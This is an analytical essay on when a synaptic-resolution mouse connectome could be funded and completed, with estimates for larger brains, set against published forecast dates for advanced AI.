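Marblestone and Payne blame the way science is funded. They argue that a university laboratory can't assign dozens of engineers to one goal for five years, because its researchers must publish to get tenure and must keep winning grants. Many grants are too small for this kind of work. In August 2026 NIH invited teams of three to six investigators to apply to a new BRAIN circuits programme. It gave them 38 days, according to The Transmitter's *Incredible shrinking grant deadlines at the BRAIN Initiative* (2026). The programme offers each team around $1 million a year, so buying one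 61-beam electron microscope would take four years of funding.

BRAIN CONNECTS has the same total budget and duration as the five-brain proposal, but NIH divided the money among 11 projects that use different methods and study different species. That is a sensible way to find out which methods work, but it leaves no single team with enough money to map a whole brain.

Governments can also concentrate money without creating an FRO. The $100 million MICrONS programme brought several institutions together to map one cubic millimetre, and Janelia has run large fly projects with its own long-term funding. Marblestone and Payne cite the Human Genome Project, which was also run by a consortium. These examples support their case for clear milestones and a large engineering budget, but not their claim that a dedicated organisation is "the only realistic path forward".

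Budget rules may make a large new award harder to fund. The Transmitter reports that NIH now pays for some multi-year grants in full at the start, which worries researchers because it leaves less money for other grants that year. Paying $150 million upfront would have used 35 per cent of BRAIN's 2026 budget, and would use 64 per cent if the budget fell to its base funding.

Another explanation is that a freely available connectome is a public good, so a drug company that paid for one would also be helping its competitors. This is a good reason to expect little money from companies, though Google's contributions show that a company may still help if it wants to develop its software or support basic research. But being a public good doesn't explain why governments and charities haven't paid, since they regularly fund public goods, including the fly maps.

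Some scientists may think smaller samples are better value. For the price of one large map, researchers could compare many animals, ages or diseases, and far more laboratories could take part. Bock's new centre takes this approach, and Wellcome also recommends many smaller samples, but in addition to mapping a whole mouse brain. The choice depends on the question. A small sample is enough to compare the eyes of sharks from clear and murky water, but it can't show how a mouse's reward circuits connect to the rest of its brain.

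Technical uncertainty probably explains more of the gap than any of these. A funder that approves a whole mouse brain today could have to pay $100 million or many billions, and no team has shown that it can cut up a brain and reliably rejoin the axons. Funding 10 cubic millimetres first limits the possible loss. The main CONNECTS grants should run until about 2028. If the teams publish their imaging costs, proofreading hours and error rates, funders can judge a larger project using measurements from blocks ten times the size of today's.

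## Forecast dates for brain maps and for advanced AI

Published dates for a first mouse connectome range from the end of 2029 to about 2041. Median forecasts for advanced AI range from 2028 to 2050, partly because forecasters define it differently. For all but the latest AI date, the mouse map would come first only if a large project began soon and used many more microscopes than currently planned.

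### Predicted dates for a mouse connectome

In 2021 John Ngai, director of the BRAIN Initiative, thought scientists could "grind through a whole mouse brain" with the technology of the time, but would probably need a decade or two. According to the Simons Foundation's *The Connected Connectome Part 2*, he also expected the technology to take at least five years to become good enough to begin in earnest.

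In 2023, Wellcome proposed a goal of mapping a whole mouse connectome within 10 to 15 years, or by 2033 to 2038. Payne predicted in December 2024 that E11 Bio's methods could produce one within five years. Marblestone and Payne promise a segmented map by the end of the second year of their five-brain project. If Congress funded the project from October 2027, the map would be due in September 2029.

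Schons, who led the work on the State of Brain Emulation report, thinks a mouse map could be possible in about five years. Schons says the NIH programme BRAIN CONNECTS aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to build the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033. The 2033 target is for equipment and methods, so the map itself would come later.

| Prediction | Implied date | Main condition |
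|---|---|---|
| Ngai, 2021 | 2031–2041 | An immediate start with 2021 technology |
| Wellcome, 2023 | 2033–2038 | Investment in better methods first |
| Payne, December 2024 | End of 2029 | Tenfold growth each year and almost no human proofreading |
| Marblestone and Payne, 2025 | Two years after funding begins | $30 million a year from Congress |
| Schons, 2026 | 2031, if a project began in 2026 | Expansion, barcodes and automatic tracing work together |

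Only Payne's prediction amounts to a fixed calendar date. Wellcome's is a goal, and the others are measured from the start of a project. None of them allows for budget cuts, although Zimmer reported in April 2025 that two successive cuts to the BRAIN Initiative had made the future of the mouse effort uncertain.

Forecasting platforms add little. The Metaculus question *Will a exascale volume of connectome be mapped* (2021) is about whether someone will publish such a map by June 2031. In October 2025 its 27 forecasters put the chance at 58 per cent, compared with the 59 per cent Metaculus showed in December 2024. Imaging a mouse brain at 10 nm would produce roughly an exabyte of data. At the voxel size of LICONN, the expansion method with the best tracing results, it would produce only about 200 petabytes, so a mouse map made by light microscopy might not count as exascale. Another Metaculus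 question is directly about milestones in mapping a mouse brain, but it had only five forecasters.

### How earlier predictions turned out

In January 2009 Bohland, Wu and colleagues proposed to make a mesoscale map of the connections of the whole mouse brain within five years, by injecting tracers or viruses. *A Proposal for Mouse Connectivity Project* (Modha, 2009) put the cost at less than $20 million. The plan did not include a synaptic map, so the lack of one in 2014 was not a failure of the plan.

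The plan's timing was about right. A project to trace connections across whole mouse brains had put its first images online by June 2012 (Future Timeline, 2012), and the Allen Institute published its mesoscale atlas in April 2014. The biologist David Anderson compared the atlas to a road map of "interstate highways and major cities", with the local streets still to come (quoted in Future Timeline, 2014). But tracers and viruses already worked in 2009, and the main task was to use them systematically. Current plans for a synaptic map, however, depend on methods that no one has yet combined or tested on a whole brain.

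Sceptics have also been wrong. When Janelia set out to map a fly's nervous system in 2008, many experts thought the aim was close to madness and would take far too much time and money, according to Libertad Digital's *Recrean el mapa de las 166.000 neuronas de la mosca* (2026). Gerry Rubin, Janelia's founding director, bet that better imaging and computing would lower the cost. They did, but the journal *Cell* didn't publish the finished map of the male fly until September 2026, 18 years after the project began.

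Recent short schedules have tended to slip. At the time of E11 Bio's 2024 pilot, the plan called for a tenfold increase in volume each year, but the company's published volume has not grown since. Schons reported that the team mapping a larval zebrafish expected to finish in 2026, but no finished map was known by early October. In September Janelia was still applying its methods to the zebrafish larva and to *Danionella*, another small transparent fish. The New Indian Express' *Scientists map 300 million connections in fruit fly brain* describes mice only as an eventual use for the fly project's techniques.

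These cases are too few to estimate a typical delay, but they suggest that a schedule deserves more trust when its methods have already worked on something close to the target's size.

### The schedule step by step

Payne's roadmap, drawing on Wellcome, allows five years for imaging a mouse brain, two for aligning and segmenting the images, and 7 to 15 for proofreading. If the stages ran one after another, the project would take 14 to 22 years. Schons gives Wellcome's upper estimate as 17 years, which makes sense if proofreading starts about two years into the project and takes 15.

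Without proofreading, the stages would take seven years if done one after another. If the software segmented the images as fast as they arrived, the map would be ready soon after the last slice, about five years from the start.

For this to happen, proofreading only has to fit within the imaging period. Over five years, Wellcome's 100,000 person-years would take 20,000 people, while the 3,600 person-years implied by PATHFINDER's claimed 84-fold gain would take 720. At the 79 seconds per correction measured in FlyWire, PATHFINDER's remaining errors would need about 4,000 people, which is difficult but conceivable. The date of the map therefore depends more on making corrections quick enough for a staff of a few thousand or fewer than on perfecting the software.

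The five to seven years are also counted from the first usable image, not from the grant. Marblestone and Payne allow a year to install microscopes and test sample preparation. That may be too short, because the Allen Institute began its project to map 10 cubic millimetres in September 2023 and had released no images three years later. If preparation took two years, a project funded at the start of 2027 would finish between the end of 2033 and the end of 2035.

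Past projects spent most of their time on work other than imaging. Mapping the male fly took about four years, including 13 months of imaging. Mapping the cubic millimetre of mouse cortex took seven years, including about six months of imaging. Imaging would take a much larger share of the time for a whole mouse brain, but a schedule made up almost entirely of microscope time leaves little room for delays.

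### What more microscopes would change

Wellcome's plan uses 20 electron microscopes for five years, or 100 microscope-years. Doubling the number of microscopes would halve the imaging time, as long as the slice-cutting machines and the computers receiving the images kept up. The table assumes that one cutting machine would take 8.56 years to slice a mouse brain and that the images fill 500 petabytes.

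| Microscopes | Imaging | Imaging, then two years of segmentation | Cutting machines | Data per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 years | 7 years | 2 | 3 gigabytes |
| 40 | 2.5 years | 4.5 years | 4 | 6 gigabytes |
| 100 | 1 year | 3 years | 9 | 16 gigabytes |
| 200 | 6 months | 2.5 years | 18 | 32 gigabytes |

Beyond about 100 microscopes, adding more saves only months unless segmentation also gets faster. More computers could speed it up, since software can segment different parts of the brain at the same time.

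All these times assume each microscope images five cubic millimetres a year, a rate no microscope has sustained over a long period. At the speed of the 61-beam microscope that imaged the human cortex sample, 20 microscopes would take about 21 years, and finishing in one year would require more than 400. Light-sheet microscopes could be much faster, and Marblestone and Payne's two-year promise depends on these microscopes keeping that speed in greatly expanded tissue.

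The need for reliability also limits how much extra money can speed up the work. Winfried Denk, a physicist who develops electron microscopes for brain mapping, told the Simons Foundation that imaging a mouse brain would take at least three years even if everything went perfectly the first time. He said the process "has to work 9,000 out of 9,000 times". If each of 9,000 steps succeeded 99.99 per cent of the time, the chance of no failures would be 41 per cent. Using many microscopes would at least let researchers discover a ruined brain sooner and start again on another.

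It would also need people who know how to do the work. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. More people work on connectomics in general, but Schons points out that much of the necessary skill comes from years of laboratory practice. Training people to run 100 microscopes takes longer than ordering the microscopes.

### What AI can speed up

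AI has already transformed the software for analyzing brain images. Sebastian Seung's group, now at Princeton, first applied convolutional networks, a type of neural network suited to images, to electron microscope images of brain tissue in 2007. The approach led to the FlyWire map of a whole fly brain. Seung Lab's *Welcome to the Connectomic Era* says the group has since closed its image analysis effort and left scaling up to a mouse brain to a company, Zetta AI. Princeton University (2025) reports that Thomas Macrina, a former student in the group, started the company, which aligns images, traces neurons and proofreads the results for other researchers.

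Better AI could improve this software within months, because developers can test a new program on existing images and run it on many computers at once. The physical steps are harder to speed up. Osmium takes days to reach the middle of a mouse brain, and gels need time to set and swell. Researchers may also discover a fault in the staining only after cutting, imaging and tracing the tissue.

AI could still save some time in the laboratory. Software might monitor the cutting machine, adjust the microscopes' focus and decide which areas to image again. But this would not shorten the exposures themselves. Over months of work, the microscopes that imaged the mouse cortex sample could deliver useful pixels at about a fifteenth of the rate they recorded during exposures. Eliminating every pause, repeat and overlap would therefore make them at most about 15 times faster, and larger gains would require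 different microscopes. In practice the gain would be less than 15-fold, because the motor that moves the slice will always need some time.

The next table applies different speed-ups to a project that takes 14 to 22 years when its stages follow one another.

| Change | Total time |
|---|---|
| None | 14–22 years |
| Segmentation and proofreading 10 times faster | 5.9–6.7 years |
| Segmentation and proofreading instant | 5 years |
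| Software 10 times faster, imaging twice as fast | 3.4–4.2 years |
| Software 10 times faster, with 100 microscopes instead of 20 | 1.9–2.7 years |

A tenfold improvement in software saves 8 to 15 years. After that, even perfect software saves less than two more years, while buying microscopes saves four. Schons expects a similar pattern and doubts that gains from AI will multiply across a process with "dozens of sequential dependencies and failure modes".

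### When advanced AI might arrive

The three forecasts below concern different achievements, so the gaps between their dates do not only reflect disagreement about the speed of progress.

| Forecast | What the AI must be able to do | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Replace all the human programmers on a leading AI project | Mid-2028 and mid-2030 (two forecasters) |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Pass a set of tests that includes a long Turing test and assembling a model car | October 2032 |
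| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | Outperform a top-tenth professional in every occupation that is mainly non-physical | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

The AI Futures Project's "automated coder" is the narrowest of these. It might still be poor at many kinds of intellectual work, but it could speed up AI research, leaving less time for findings about the brain to influence how developers train their systems. Metaculus's definition requires some physical skill, which could delay the date even if an AI could already do most office work. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition is stricter than "most human intellectual work", because it would not be met if people still did better in even one occupation.

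The institute's median expert gives an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree such AI exists before 2100. The median date of 2050 is conditional on that happening, so the overall chance by 2050 is roughly 40 per cent. The institute's superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting tournaments, give a median of 2047 under the same condition.

AI able to do most intellectual work could plausibly arrive at any time between the first and last of these dates. Each date is also a median, so a forecaster who gives mid-2030 thinks such AI is as likely to arrive after then as before.

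### When the mouse map would come first

The table shows how late imaging can start for a map to be finished before a given AI date, under three versions of the project. The slowest includes Wellcome's full proofreading time. The second has no separate proofreading stage, and the third also omits that stage but uses 100 microscopes. The ranges for the last two depend on whether segmentation keeps up with imaging.

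| AI date | 14–22 years | 5–7 years | 1–3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2028 | 2006–2014 | Mid-2021 to mid-2023 | Mid-2025 to mid-2027 |
| Mid-2030 | 2008–2016 | Mid-2023 to mid-2025 | Mid-2027 to mid-2029 |
| October 2032 | 2010–2018 | Late 2025 to late 2027 | Late 2029 to late 2031 |
| 2050 | 2028–2036 | 2043–2045 | 2047–2049 |

If advanced AI arrives in 2028, the mouse map will almost certainly be finished later. To finish first, a project would have to begin imaging by mid-2027 at five times the speed of Wellcome's plan, and no one has committed the money. If AI arrives in mid-2030, the map has a small chance of being finished first, but the project would need many microscopes, nearly automatic tracing and almost no preparation time. If AI arrives in October 2032, 20 microscopes would be enough only if imaging began by late 2027 and the software kept up with it. Even a slow project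 could finish by 2050 if it began imaging in the next few years.

These are deadlines for completing the map, and using it to design AI would take more time. In the plan by Marblestone and Payne, the public search for shared reward circuits is in the fourth year, up to two years after the first mouse map. Allowing two years for this work makes every deadline in the table two years earlier. Understanding a brain well enough to simulate its behaviour could take far longer. Researchers published the worm's wiring in 1986, yet ten forecasters on Metaculus give a median of 2063 for a digital model that reproduces the worm's full range of behaviour with at least 90 per cent accuracy.

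If general AI advances quickly, tracing software will probably improve as well, but the brain still has to be stained, cut and imaged. Faster progress therefore tends to bring advanced AI forward by more than it does the map. If AI stalls, a mapping project has more time but may also need years of human proofreading. The map is most likely to come first if specialised tracing programs keep improving while general AI does not. This is plausible because PATHFINDER was trained on examples of neurons and needs no broad knowledge of the world.

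A deliberate slowdown in AI could create the same conditions if it restricted only the most capable general systems, but it would have to last for years for the map to come first. A project funded at the start of 2027 that spends two years preparing would finish between the end of 2033 and the end of 2035. To let it finish first, developers would have to delay an AI otherwise due in mid-2030 by about three and a half to five and a half years, and one due in October 2032 by about one to three years. Pauses of a few weeks or months would matter only if the two dates were already very close.

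A slowdown that limited the use of large computing clusters could delay segmentation, which might be the slowest remaining step for a project with many microscopes. AI companies that lost income might also spend less on basic research, and Google currently contributes both staff and computing to the mouse work. An exemption for scientific image analysis would avoid the delay to segmentation but not the cuts in research spending.

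### Monkey and human maps

No one is known to have published a date for a complete monkey connectome at synaptic resolution. The next table scales up the imaging time in Wellcome's mouse plan by brain volume.

| Brain | Microscope-years | Time with 100 microscopes | Microscopes needed to finish in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 100 | 1 year | 20 |
| Marmoset | 1,160 | 12 years | 230 |
| Macaque | 20,800 | 208 years | 4,200 |
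| Human | 240,000 | 2,400 years | 48,000 |

A marmoset map is the only one of the three larger maps that a project could make by moderately enlarging a successful mouse facility. If the mouse map is finished between the end of 2033 and the end of 2035, a team spends two years adapting the methods, and imaging and segmentation take another five to seven years with 230 microscopes, the marmoset map would be finished between about 2040 and 2044. That is well after the AI dates from Metaculus and the AI Futures Project but before 2050. The map would come before advanced AI only if someone funded a project about 12 times the size of the mouse project, without a long gap between the two, and advanced AI took until the 2040s.

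Mapping a macaque brain on the same schedule as a marmoset brain would require 18 times as many microscopes. With electron microscopes at current speeds, that would be larger than any project connectomics has attempted, so a macaque map before 2050 probably depends on fast light-sheet imaging and tracing that needs almost no human correction.

Predictions for humans are mostly about emulations, which require more than a map. Schons considers a first human brain emulation possible by the late 2040s on optimistic assumptions, but says it could easily take another 20 to 50 years. Schons suggests the 2030s for a mouse emulation, with a possible delay of ten years. In May 2026 the Allen Institute described human emulation as probably a few decades away, and estimated three to eight years for a zebrafish or fruit fly. An emulation of this kind needs a wiring map, so the map would have to come earlier.

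Collins and colleagues come closest to giving a date for the map itself. In 2024 they estimated that it would take 25 to 50 years with light microscopy, which implies a date between 2049 and 2074. Clay Reid of the Allen Institute told the Simons Foundation that the map would take several decades with electron microscopy.

If a human brain map took until the late 2040s, AI developers would have to delay an AI due in October 2032 by about 15 years, or one due in mid-2030 by about 18 years, for the map to come first. The map has a better chance of coming first on the figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which imply about a 60 per cent chance that AI meeting its strict definition will not exist by 2050. Even then, the map would have to arrive near the early end of the estimates to come first.

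Advanced AI could shorten the wait for a human map by tracing neurons without human help and designing better instruments, but factories would still have to build thousands of microscopes, and a team would have to preserve and cut the brain. A mouse map might also shorten the wait. Reid expects the step from mouse to human to be easier than the step from fly to mouse, partly because wiring rules learned from the mouse could remove the need to map every synapse. A human map that relied on these rules might arrive much sooner, but some of its connections would be predictions, and it would be least reliable where a person's wiring departs from the rules.
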